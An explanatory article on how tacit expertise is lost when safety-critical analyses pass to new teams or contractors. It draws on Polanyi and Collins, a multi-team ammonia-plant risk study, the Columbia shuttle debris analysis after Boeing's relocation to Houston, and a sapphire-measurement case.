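# Loss of tacit expertise when safety-critical analyses are reassigned to new teams or contractors

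## What is tacit expertise, and where does it sit in a safety analysis?

Tacit expertise is skill and judgement that people use in their work but have not written down, and in some cases could not. Philosophers and sociologists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly among scientists, doctors and craftsmen. It matters to the safety of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants because the organisations that run them rely on expert analyses. Those analyses can pass to different people when a company closes an office, merges two departments or hires a contractor.

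A safety-critical analysis is an assessment that, if wrong, could let a dangerous system operate. One example is an engineer's prediction of whether a damaged spacecraft will survive re-entry. Another is a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) produce a newer kind, the AI evaluation, to judge risk. It is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do.

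Any safety analysis relies partly on explicit knowledge, meaning documents, code, equations and data that anyone can copy without the author's help. The rest is tacit expertise held by the analysts, who know roughly when a model stops being valid, which result to doubt, and whom to call about it. Copying the files to a new team transfers only the explicit part. The new team can then issue numbers and signed reports for years before anybody notices that something is missing. A well-known case is the analysis of debris damage to the space shuttle, which moved from California to Texas before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

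### Polanyi, Collins and the kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts by observing that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the physics, though nobody learns to ride by memorising it. To correct a tilt of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer towards the side of the tilt, along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α.

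He explains this in terms of attention. A skilled person attends to a whole while relying on many particulars outside her attention. Someone feeling their way with a stick notices what the far end touches but hardly notices the pressure on their palm. Because the skilled person does not focus on the particulars, she usually cannot list them, and trying to watch them can spoil her performance, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and seizes up.

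This applies to perception and diagnosis as well as to bodily skills. Polanyi points out that medical students struggle for weeks before they can see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and that a textbook list of symptoms is useless to them until they have applied it at the bedside. He also relies on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but, when questioned, could not say which ones they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years and then confirmed it. An analyst who distrusts a plot but cannot say why may be in much the same position, though she may also be wrong.

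Polanyi concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". A person who has never seen a car can memorise a driving manual, but must still work out which objects the words refer to and then practise until they no longer think about the text. On this view, a procedure for a safety analysis always relies on a reader who already has knowledge that the procedure does not contain.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who came to the subject by studying how laboratories learned to build a new laser, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than necessary. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides it into three kinds, according to what keeps people from putting it into words.

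- Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason: someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Iranian engineers, in an episode that Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, recounts, had ample information about centrifuges but lost a number of them before discovering that technicians must wear fabric gloves during assembly, since a trace of sweat unbalances the machine.
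- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people pick it up by living among those who have it, as a cyclist learns to ride in traffic.

The division matters because better documentation could preserve only some kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. His example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Safety analysts constantly have to make the same kind of judgement.

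The kinds of tacit expertise are hard to tell apart for a person who lacks them. Collins stresses that they mostly occur together, and people learn each kind the same way, by spending time with somebody who has it. A receiving team therefore cannot easily know which of its gaps a page of notes would have filled.

A little evidence on the proportions comes from medicine. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, describes a study in which he and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during routine visits and then interviewed them about the recordings. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had failed to notice at the time. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write tacit knowledge down. But interviews collect only what people can put into words, so the method probably favours relational knowledge, and findings from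 a clinic may not apply to engineering.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins's scheme classifies tasks when it should classify knowledge. If engineers build a robot that balances a bicycle by formula, Collins counts the skill as less tacit than before, even though human riders can explain it no better. The objection matters in practice because a procedure that someone could in principle write for an analysis is little help to a receiving team if the originating team never wrote it.

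### What the documents leave open

Some of the most useful evidence on how far documents determine the results of a safety analysis comes from ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. All the teams received the same documentation, could visit the site, and shared the answers to one another's questions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine et al., 2002) compares their results. Six teams gave numerical estimates of how often each accident would happen, and for some accidents these differed by four orders of magnitude. For a rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads ammonia trucks, the estimates ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in seven million.

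Lauridsen and colleagues describe "operational" uncertainty, the variation that comes from analysts' choices, constraints and background, but do not refer to tacit knowledge. The teams also came from different countries and had different methods and data, so the spread does not measure tacit expertise alone. Because there was no originating team, the project could not show how much is lost in a handover. It does show where competent people working from the same file diverge, and those places match the ordinary steps of an analysis fairly well.

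An analysis begins when someone decides which accident to study, which failure starts it, and which parts of the plant fall inside the boundary. Lauridsen and colleagues gave scenario definition their highest rating for influence on the calculated risk. The teams in their study also meant different things by "catastrophic" and "likely". A report normally states the chosen boundary but seldom records what was considered and left out, or why, so a receiving team may reopen a settled question or, worse, fail to notice that a change to the system means it needs revisiting.

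The analysts next choose a model. Every model has a validated range, the conditions under which somebody has checked it against reality. Manuals often give this range, but they rarely explain how inaccurate the model is outside it or which colleague found that out. In the ammonia study, the usual models did not apply to one very long pipeline. For escaping gas, the analysts had to decide whether to treat the cloud as light, neutral or heavy, and the choice made a considerable difference. No model includes a rule for when to select it. Henry makes the same point about diagnosis, where a doctor has to be able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn before choosing the decision algorithm for rashes.

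The teams' differences over inputs are perhaps the most surprising, because inputs look more like plain fact. In estimating how often a certain ten-inch pipe would rupture, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and others counted 900. One assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was in use all the time. Teams that consulted the same source of failure data sometimes took different numbers from it. Anyone can copy the chosen number from a spreadsheet, but usually only the person who entered it knows why they chose it. This is the simplest sort of relational knowledge, and a sentence in a comment field would have preserved it.

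Somebody then has to read the output and decide whether it looks right. Lauridsen and colleagues note that different analysts using the same computer code often get significantly different results. They also cite an earlier European exercise on systems reliability, in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. An inexperienced reader who trusts the stated range will therefore be too confident. An experienced reader has a rough idea of what a sensible answer would be and remembers the code's past failures, which is more like the trained eye for an X-ray than anything in a manual.

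Judging how worried to be is a separate step. At a frequency of one in 100,000 per year, one team estimated that a single accident would affect 20 people, and another estimated 2,000. The figures are deliberately high because the organisers invented a dense population near the plant. All the teams that made the calculation agreed that the plant exceeded the tolerable limit, so the disagreement would not have changed the verdict. For a plant nearer the limit, the choice of team could have decided it. Most of the unwritten knowledge at this step seems to be collective in Collins's sense. It concerns how much caution is normal and how thin a margin people in the field have learned to accept.

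The last step, which ASSURANCE did not test, is to tell someone. An analyst needs to know who has the authority to stop the operation, who will take a doubtful result seriously, and how strongly to word a warning so that it is not lost when someone summarises it. An organisation chart shows who has authority but little of the rest. This knowledge also goes out of date fastest, since a reorganisation can make it wrong overnight, even for people who have not moved.

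Although their estimates differed enormously, the six teams agreed on which accident was the least probable, and nearly all of them agreed on which were the most probable. Newcomers with good documents and sound training may therefore rank the hazards about right, even if they misjudge their size.

AI evaluations go through the same steps. Evaluators decide what danger to test for and choose the tasks. Much of the work that follows is capability elicitation, getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The developer then usually reports the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its testing. The implications for release depend on the company safety framework, the developer's policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Sometimes an outside organisation, called a third-party evaluator, does the testing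 or reviews the findings.

### How an analysis changes hands

A reassignment is any change that gives an analysis to different people. Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*, a guide by a former inspector at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists changes to roles, reporting lines, staffing levels and location, as well as outsourcing, downsizing and centralisation. The differences between reassignments that matter for tacit expertise are who leaves, whom the receiving team can still ask, and who is accountable for the result.

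| Form of reassignment | Who leaves the analysis | Who stays reachable | Who becomes responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | People who move to other duties under the same employer | Most of the originating team, if their new managers spare the time | Another manager or department, sometimes not clearly named |
| Relocation | Those who decline to move, or whose jobs stay behind | Those who moved; the others mainly through goodwill | The same organisation at a new site |
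| Layoff | Those whom the employer dismisses | Few, and they owe the employer nothing | Remaining colleagues, on top of their existing work |
| Outsourcing | The in-house team, unless the contractor hires them | Whoever the contract provides for | The contractor for the work; usually the customer for the safety of the system |
| Gap in the work | Everyone, gradually | Retired people, if anyone | Whoever restarts it |

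Organizational changes are often of more than one kind. A relocation that half the staff refuse is in effect also a layoff. Experts who stay with the company can also be out of reach in practice. Esso moved its experienced engineers from its gas plant at Longford, Australia, to Melbourne in 1992. They still worked for Esso, but according to Human Factors 101, the inquiry into the 1998 explosion at Longford found that the plant's operators had lost access to them.

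An overlap period, in which both teams do the analysis together, is easiest to arrange when the original team still works for the same employer. Staff turnover by itself need not cause serious harm. Aircraft carriers replace their crews continually, but only a few people at a time, so newcomers work among people who already know the job. Researchers use carriers as their standard example of a high-reliability organisation, which is one that runs hazardous operations over long periods with very few serious accidents.

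When a contractor does the analysis, the customer still has to decide whether to believe the result. To do that, it must remain an "intelligent customer", an organisation with enough expertise of its own to specify, understand and challenge what it buys. If the whole originating team moves to the contractor, the analysis may be as good as before, but the customer can no longer judge its quality.

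A gap in the work is the easiest form to overlook, because nobody decides to hand anything over. The work stops, the people who could do it retire, and only the files remain. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examine an extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that if nuclear weapons design ceased and no new generation learned it from the old, the weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, have been uninvented, and that developing them again would partly require reinvention rather than copying.

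## What happened when the shuttle's debris analysis moved from California to Texas?

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, at the end of a sixteen-day mission, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, spent a week estimating the damage, and concluded that the crew could land safely. Boeing engineers in Houston did the central calculation, which they had only just taken over from colleagues in Huntington Beach, California.

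The fullest account is *Report Volume I* (2003) by the independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The board treated the relocation as one of many weaknesses. People at Boeing disagreed about whether it had mattered.

### Who moved and who stayed

On 31 July 2001 Boeing (2001) announced that it would redistribute about 1,100 jobs in its human space flight business, many of them from Southern California to Texas and Florida. The company wanted to cut costs and put engineers nearer their customers, NASA and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most of the shuttle's operations. Headquarters and design work would stay in Huntington Beach, but engineering support for shuttles already in service would move. The manager of the business promised to "take all necessary steps to maintain our critical skills and 'heritage' knowledge", so the company evidently saw that the move put this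 knowledge at risk.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing to Move Jobs Out of State*, the move would take 12 to 18 months. NASA was looking for savings because the International Space Station was an estimated $4 billion over budget. Boeing offered a relocation package to employees who moved and said it would make every effort to find another job at the company for those who did not.

About 80% of the 500 engineers in California refused to move to Texas, the Los Angeles Times later reported in *Boeing Brain Drain Linked to Shuttle Disaster*, so Boeing had to hire and train new people there. Boeing had planned to relocate the team but ended up replacing most of it. But experienced engineers still worked at Huntington Beach, California, during *Columbia*'s final flight, and they could have answered questions.

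According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle programme completed a formal risk assessment of the move in October 2002. The programme predicted a higher risk to shuttle missions until the end of 2003, because so few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and United Space Alliance drew up a transition plan in response, but it ran only to January 2003, eleven months before the period of higher risk was expected to end. The Board found that they had not fully carried out the plan and that the training of the replacements was "not uniform".

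In an earlier chapter, the Board describes the training more favorably, saying that interviews after the accident suggested the Houston engineers had received good and sufficient instruction. Both accounts could be true if some people were trained better than others. Either way, the Board judged that the Houston group's communications and theoretical understanding of the main damage model were not yet at the level of a more senior team.

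Boeing finished handing over the damage model to the Houston team in January 2003. *Columbia* launched on 16 January, on the first mission for which that team alone was responsible for the debris analysis.

### The Crater model

Brittle, heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of the shuttle. The front edges of the wings, which get hotter, had panels of a composite called reinforced carbon-carbon. The model that changed hands, called Crater, is an equation for how deep a piece of debris will dig into a tile. Engineers first wrote it in 1966, during the Apollo programme, to assess damage from micrometeoroids, and modified it for the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985. The Board gives it as:

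p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρₚ^0.27 · (V − V∗)^(2/3) / (Sₜ^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6))

The terms are:

- p, the depth of penetration;
- L and d, the length and diameter of the piece of foam;
- ρₚ, the density of the foam;
- V, the part of the foam's velocity at right angles to the tile (the Board's list has "foam" here, presumably by mistake);
- V∗, the velocity needed to break through the tile's hard coating;
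- Sₜ and ρₜ, the compressive strength and density of the tile;
- 0.0195, an empirical constant, which makes the results fit the tests.

Large, dense or fast debris makes a deeper hole, and a strong, dense tile makes it shallower. The angle of impact matters because only the part of the velocity directed into the tile affects the depth. The engineers estimated that *Columbia*'s foam was travelling at about 750 feet per second and struck at less than 20 degrees to the surface. At 20 degrees, the velocity into the tile would have been about 257 feet per second.

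If the foam's shape, material and speed stay the same, the depth predicted by the equation is proportional to the foam's diameter. A piece with 640 times the volume is about 8.6 times as wide, so the predicted hole is about 8.6 times as deep. The equation gives an answer for a piece of any size, but experiments are needed to show whether real foam and tiles behave as it predicts.

The experiments covered a small range. Engineers ran preliminary ice drop tests in 1978 and fired sprayed-on foam at tiles in 1979 and 1999. The largest projectile had a volume of 3 cubic inches, and the targets were single tiles, not groups of tiles as fitted to the shuttle. Nobody tested anything bigger because nobody believed that bigger debris could hit the vehicle. The Board compared the validated range with the foam that struck *Columbia*:

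| Quantity | Validated range | *Columbia*'s foam |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |

During the flight, the team's larger estimate of the foam's size was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The Board later settled on 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times, which makes no practical difference. But the equation does not use volume, so an analyst who checked the inputs one at a time would have found speed, density and proportions within limits. Only the diameter would have been outside them, by a factor of three, which looks much less alarming than a factor of 640.

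### Why "conservative" did not mean safe

Within the validated range, Crater usually predicted deeper damage than the engineers measured, so they called it conservative, meaning that its errors were on the safe side. But they had observed this with small bits of foam and ice, and nothing in the equation ensured that it would hold in other cases. Outside the validated limits, according to the Board, Crater's precision was unknown, so the true damage could have been less or more than predicted.

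The team needed a physical reason to assume that Crater would still err on the safe side for foam with 640 times the volume of the test pieces. One of its own briefing slides, which the Board reproduces, contained a reason to doubt this. In the tests, Crater had greatly overpredicted how easily foam would get through a tile's coating. Soft foam needs a lot of energy to break that hard surface, but it can do significant damage once through. According to the slide, the speed needed to break through also varied with the projectile's volume and mass, and was about 200 feet per second for a 3-cubic-inch piece.

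The model probably seemed cautious at least partly because the coating stopped small pieces that the equation predicted would penetrate. A 3-cubic-inch piece of this foam weighs about two grams. The block that hit *Columbia* weighed 2.7 pounds, according to the estimate used after the accident. The coating is very unlikely to have protected equally well against both.

The depth the equation predicts is sensitive to the threshold speed. With a threshold of 200 feet per second, an impact at 257 exceeds it by only 57, and only this excess counts toward penetrating the tile. If the threshold for a heavy block were 100, the excess would be 157 and the predicted hole about twice as deep. The figure of 100 is hypothetical, since nobody had measured the threshold for a heavy block.

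Soon after the accident, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford engineer who had led a study of tile damage in 1990, told the Los Angeles Times in *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* that Boeing had judged Crater conservative from very few samples, which was "going a bit fast". She also asked why the supposed worst case didn't consider that the foam might have hit badly glued tiles, since she and her colleagues had found evidence of failed bonding years before.

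Some structural computer codes could handle larger projectiles and more materials than Crater, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because matching their results to test data would have taken a long time. Crater was quick, and engineers normally used it on launch day to decide whether ice on the fuel tank was a threat. They had never before used it for a shuttle already in orbit.

### How the team read the results

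The calculation took place over the weekend of 18 and 19 January, as engineers from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing were forming the Debris Assessment Team to study the strike. The Board later found the team's first estimates of the foam's size and speed remarkably accurate, so any serious error came afterwards, in working out what damage the foam had done.

The Boeing engineer who ran Crater held the company's certification for it and had formal training from senior staff in Houston, but had used the program only twice before. The engineer had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam but did not consult the people at Huntington Beach, who had performed or overseen every Crater analysis up to that flight.

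Crater predicted that the foam might have dug more than three inches into areas where the tile was less than two inches thick, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the prediction was accurate, the hot gas of re-entry could reach the shuttle's aluminium frame.

The team gave two reasons for doubting Crater's result. Crater had overpredicted damage in the small-scale tests, and its equation treats a tile as uniform, whereas real tiles have a much stronger "densified" layer at the bottom. The team assumed that this layer would stop the foam but, according to the Board, had no theory or experiment to support that assumption for debris of that size.

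Later calculations relied on the same assumption. In a landing gear door case finished on 26 January, the engineers assumed a gouge about 7 inches wide and 30 inches long that reached down to the densified layer. They calculated the heating and stress, and found higher temperatures but no burn-through. The heating calculation may have been sound, but it could not show whether the actual damage was deeper than the engineers had assumed.

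Experienced analysts often overrule their models, and knowing when to do so is a large part of their tacit expertise. The Houston team overruled its model without much experience of how the model failed. It doubted the alarming result and trusted the reassuring explanation, although the same gap in the test data undermined both.

The reasoning about the wing's leading edge was weaker still. The engineers had a similar formula for its carbon panels, and others had validated that formula in 1984 by firing ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. It was meant to help designers decide how thick the panels should be, not to predict damage in flight. According to the formula, an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the panels.

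A separate study of where the debris might have gone produced fifteen possible impacts. Twelve were on tiles, and only one was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees, which was above the 15-degree limit. The team argued that foam would do less harm than ice because it is less dense, and judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. This argument was only qualitative, although at the same speed, going from 15 to 21 degrees increases the velocity into the panel by about 38% and nearly doubles the energy of that motion. Some of the team's engineers were uncomfortable with the argument, but nobody did another analysis.

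The foam had hit the leading edge. In July 2003 investigators fired a block of foam of about 1,200 cubic inches at a replica of the wing at 777 feet per second, and it blew a large hole in the panel it struck. The engineers' data on ice had been a poor guide because ice gouges the surface, while the foam, as the Los Angeles Times explained, broke through by blunt force.

### What the team knew and did not ask

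The Houston engineers still knew the validated range after the move, and they knew that their analysis was far outside it. When they presented their findings to the managers of the flight's engineering support room on 24 January, they stressed that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the database and that they did not know exactly where it had hit.

The slide on Crater was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line, where it was easy to miss, compared the foam's estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches with the 3 cubic inches used in tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whom the Board cites, suggested that the title should have said that the test data showed the models were irrelevant. An hour after the 40-minute briefing, the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight, heard a spoken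 summary of about three minutes and asked no technical questions.

The Houston team also used thermal data that Huntington Beach staff in California had obtained from two earlier flights with tile damage, and Boeing was comparing predicted and measured damage from one of those flights. The explicit knowledge was in reasonable order, but the team lacked someone with long experience of Crater to help decide how much to trust the result.

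The Board only partly explains why nobody called the California engineers. It says that "contractual arrangements" connected with the transition discouraged the Houston team from making full use of them, but not what those arrangements were. NASA's engineers and the programme's managers also failed to ask Huntington Beach for help, although the October assessment had warned them about this group.

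The team may also have had less influence because it was new. Boeing analysts asked a NASA tile expert, Calvin Schomburg, why they were working so hard if managers already believed the damage was minor. By their account, Schomburg replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise. This is a single remark, recalled after the accident, but it suggests that a team taking over an analysis can lack influence as well as expertise.

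### How much did the move matter?

Boeing denied that the relocation had weakened its engineering. Steve Oswald, the company's shuttle programme manager, told the Los Angeles Times that Boeing had made extensive efforts to train people and record twenty years of know-how from Huntington Beach. He conceded that some key people had left, but said the new team was stronger overall and that being close to NASA's Johnson Space Center had improved communication.

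Engineers at Huntington Beach told investigators that they would have reached different conclusions. Oswald replied that if they had thought so, they should have come forward during the mission. That is a fair criticism of anyone who knew the details at the time, but the new arrangement had left the California engineers without a direct part in the analysis. One colleague, an anonymous engineer, said people at the plant widely believed that the California staff would not have made the same errors. Another thought the Texas staff were well trained and equal to the California staff in some areas but not in all.

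The most specific account of what the California team would have done is second-hand. According to Oswald, its engineers said they too would have cleared the leading edge, but would have warned NASA that the foam could have done catastrophic damage to the tiles. NASA would then have received a warning about the foam, but for the wrong reason, since the fatal damage was to the leading edge.

The claim about the carbon panels is easy to believe. The belief that foam could not hurt them was common throughout the programme, and the relevant tests had been missing since long before the move, so Huntington Beach had no such knowledge to hand over. The claim about the tiles is harder to judge. The engineers gave their opinion after the accident, when everyone knew that the reassuring answer was wrong, and they had reason to resent the relocation. Experienced teams can also disagree widely over the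 same evidence, as the study of the ammonia plant showed. Still, the claim is plausible because Crater had predicted full penetration, and the engineers could have given a warning simply by believing that result, or at least by refusing to explain it away.

A warning could have strengthened the case for photographs of the wing. Staff made three separate requests for pictures from military equipment. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, ended the effort after asking several managers whether they had a formal requirement for the pictures. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and has said publicly that she did not know its members wanted images. The team now believed it had to demonstrate a "mandatory" need for the pictures, but it needed the pictures to show how bad the damage was. A firm prediction of burn-through from a senior team might have been enough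 to justify the request.

At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if managers had established before 22 January that the damage was potentially catastrophic. There would have been just enough time for a rescue. *Columbia*'s crew could have stretched their supplies until the morning of 15 February, and NASA could have had another shuttle, *Atlantis*, ready to launch by 10 February. The Board called a rescue challenging but feasible. It would have required clear evidence of damage, rushed preparations with no errors, and a willingness to expose a second crew to the same risk of foam strikes.

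The timing also limits how much the transfer can be blamed. Managers had signalled on 17 January, before any analysis began, that they saw no safety issue. Years of foam strikes without disaster had taught them to treat such damage as a repair job, a habit that sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. The Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that Boeing's reports had influenced all the key decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with managers' refusal of the photographs two days before Boeing's engineers presented their results. The reports seem to have confirmed what managers already thought and given them a technical reason to stop worrying.

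NASA also faced schedule pressure because it was determined to launch a major section of the space station by 19 February 2004. Most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next flight, not *Columbia*. One communication failure happened entirely inside NASA. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, requested photographs on behalf of the whole group, but he sent the request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers assumed it wasn't urgent.

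These causes are partly linked to the move. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traces much of the trouble to a decade in which the shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power and NASA cut staff and outsourced work. The search for savings was one reason the debris analysis moved to Texas, and it also left the programme with little room for delays.

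The Board gave the transfer limited weight in its conclusions. Its formal statement of organisational causes covers budgets, schedules, culture and communication, but not the relocation. Elsewhere the Board calls the Crater analysts inexperienced but says the wider Debris Assessment Team, which included specialists from several organisations, had the right expertise. It says only that the Huntington Beach engineers "might have cautioned" against using Crater so far outside its limits. One of the newspaper's sources close to the Board thought the move had done some harm, but said "we might never know" whether the old team would have reached a different conclusion.

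The transfer gave the calculation to an engineer with little practice and removed the supervision that Huntington Beach had provided. This probably made the misreading of the tile result more likely, and it certainly left fewer people who could catch it. Nobody has shown that the transfer caused the decision not to photograph the wing or the mistake about the leading edge, which the California engineers would apparently have made as well. Its most likely harm was the loss of a warning about the tiles, which would have concerned the wrong part of the wing but might have persuaded somebody to look.

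## Why can the knowledge not simply be written down?

Before the debris analysis moved to Houston, Boeing tried to record what its California engineers knew, but the Houston team still had too little experience to judge Crater's result. Better notes can help when knowledge is missing only because nobody took the time to write it down. However, experts also leave out things they do automatically, and no author can explain a detail that nobody knows is important.

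### Knowledge that nobody took the time to record

For decades, workers at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made plutonium pits, the cores of American nuclear warheads, and documented each process in detail. The plant has closed, but according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), its records still help the laboratory make better decisions. By contrast, the makers of Fogbank, a classified warhead material discussed below, kept few records, and their successors struggled to produce it. The comparison is rough, because the products differ and the laboratory has an interest in praising its own archive, but it suggests that written records can preserve a good deal of knowledge.

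People neglect to write things down partly because doing so benefits somebody else, perhaps years later. They also find it hard to guess what a stranger will need. Collins calls this problem "mismatched salience". A difficult procedure has countless details that might matter, and the newcomer does not know which ones to ask about.

### Measuring the Q of sapphire

In his laser study of the 1970s, Collins found no laboratory that had succeeded from written sources alone. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a later case in more detail. Physicists in Moscow had for about twenty years been making a measurement that no Western group could match.

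The quality factor of a crystal, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, and the size of the vibration takes a time τ to fall to 37% of its starting value, then Q = πfτ. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had got beyond about 5 × 10⁷. At 40,000 vibrations a second, typical of the small crystals in these experiments, τ is about 53 minutes for the Russian figure and less than seven minutes for the best Western one.

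To measure the Q, an experimenter hangs a cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to track the vibration as it fades. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is. It is hard to get a reading that is too high by mistake. This gave Western physicists some reason to believe the Russians. Some still doubted them, and others wondered whether the Moscow crystals were special.

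In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions with it but measured a Q no higher than 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. The group still trusted him because they had watched him work. He came back in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a week with about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 10⁸. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America.

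Some of what the Glasgow group learned from Chekhov would have been easy to write down. They had been pumping air out for two and a half hours before every run, while Chekhov took half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also hung the crystal on a very short thread, which wasted fewer runs. His group had published a diagram of this arrangement in a book, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic. The book also mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The Glasgow group used a different grease until they saw Chekhov at work.

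Other parts were much harder to put into words, such as how much grease to use. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One of the Glasgow experimenters judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, and could say only that he had a feel for it. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that it worked only with some people's skin.

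The leader of the Glasgow group thought patience was the main thing the group had learned. If several runs in a morning gave the same value, they used to accept it as the Q of the crystal. Chekhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a result. Written instructions can include advice to be patient, but they give little idea of how much patience is enough.

The case does not prove that people must work side by side. Chekhov brought silk thread and a good crystal as well as his skills, so better materials may explain part of the improvement. An Australian group reported briefly in July 1999 that it had independently matched the Russian results using tungsten wire. But a member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which suggests that he had learned the skill and could use it elsewhere.

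The Glasgow physicists also had a number to aim for, so they knew they were failing. A team taking over a safety analysis often has no such target, and an engineer who runs a damage model without the necessary judgement will still get an answer that may not look wrong.

Collins suggests that scientists should at least record how difficult a piece of work was. In his invented example, an author reports that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven. For a safety analysis, the analysts might similarly note how many times they reran the model, which results they rejected, and what finally convinced them. They could write this in a few minutes to warn the next team not to accept the first plausible result.

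### How much do experts leave out?

Researchers who study surgical training have tried to measure how much experts omit when they explain their work. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three experts taught cricothyrotomy, an operation to open a patient's airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the teaching and compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps that three other surgeons had helped compile.

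On average, the experts left out 10 of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge on the list, 14 of the 27 actions, and 73% of the five decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just mentioning it, only 13% of the time.

The finding about decisions fits a figure that trainers often quote. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, by Yates, Feldon and Clark, states as a general rule that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The figure appears in the description of a course on overcoming this problem, so it is a rule of thumb from people who teach the remedy. The surgical result is weak support for it, because with three surgeons and five decisions, 73% is about eleven omissions out of a possible fifteen. Engineers, who usually put more of their reasoning on paper, might omit less.

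Experts may also leave out steps that they could describe if asked. In interviews, the same three surgeons mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 steps when they described the operation unaided, and 31 when they were prompted.

The prompts came from cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out how experts think as they work. Global Cognition, a website for practitioners, cites an estimate that more than 100 versions are in use. A typical one goes roughly like this:

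1. The interviewer reads the manuals and past reports, talks informally to people in the field, and chooses which parts of the work to study.
2. The expert describes the task from beginning to end without help.
3. The interviewer goes back over the account, perhaps with a recording of the expert at work, and asks about each step. What did you notice that made you do this? What else could you have done? How exactly do you do it, and what would a beginner get wrong?
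4. The interviewer turns the answers into a list of steps and decisions, compares it with the lists from other experts, and asks them to correct it.
5. The interviewer puts the result into a form that others can use, such as a checklist or a training course.

At Huntington Beach, an interviewer might have asked the engineers to go through an old case in which Crater predicted deep damage and they decided not to believe it, and then, more usefully, asked what would have made them believe it. If they could answer, the next team would have learned much more from them than from the model's validated range.

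Writing the knowledge down mainly takes skilled people's time. The surgical study covered one short operation and needed six surgeons, as well as researchers to film, transcribe, interview and compare. A safety analysis that uses several models, each with its own awkward cases, would need far more, often when the experts are busy with their last deadlines or looking for other jobs.

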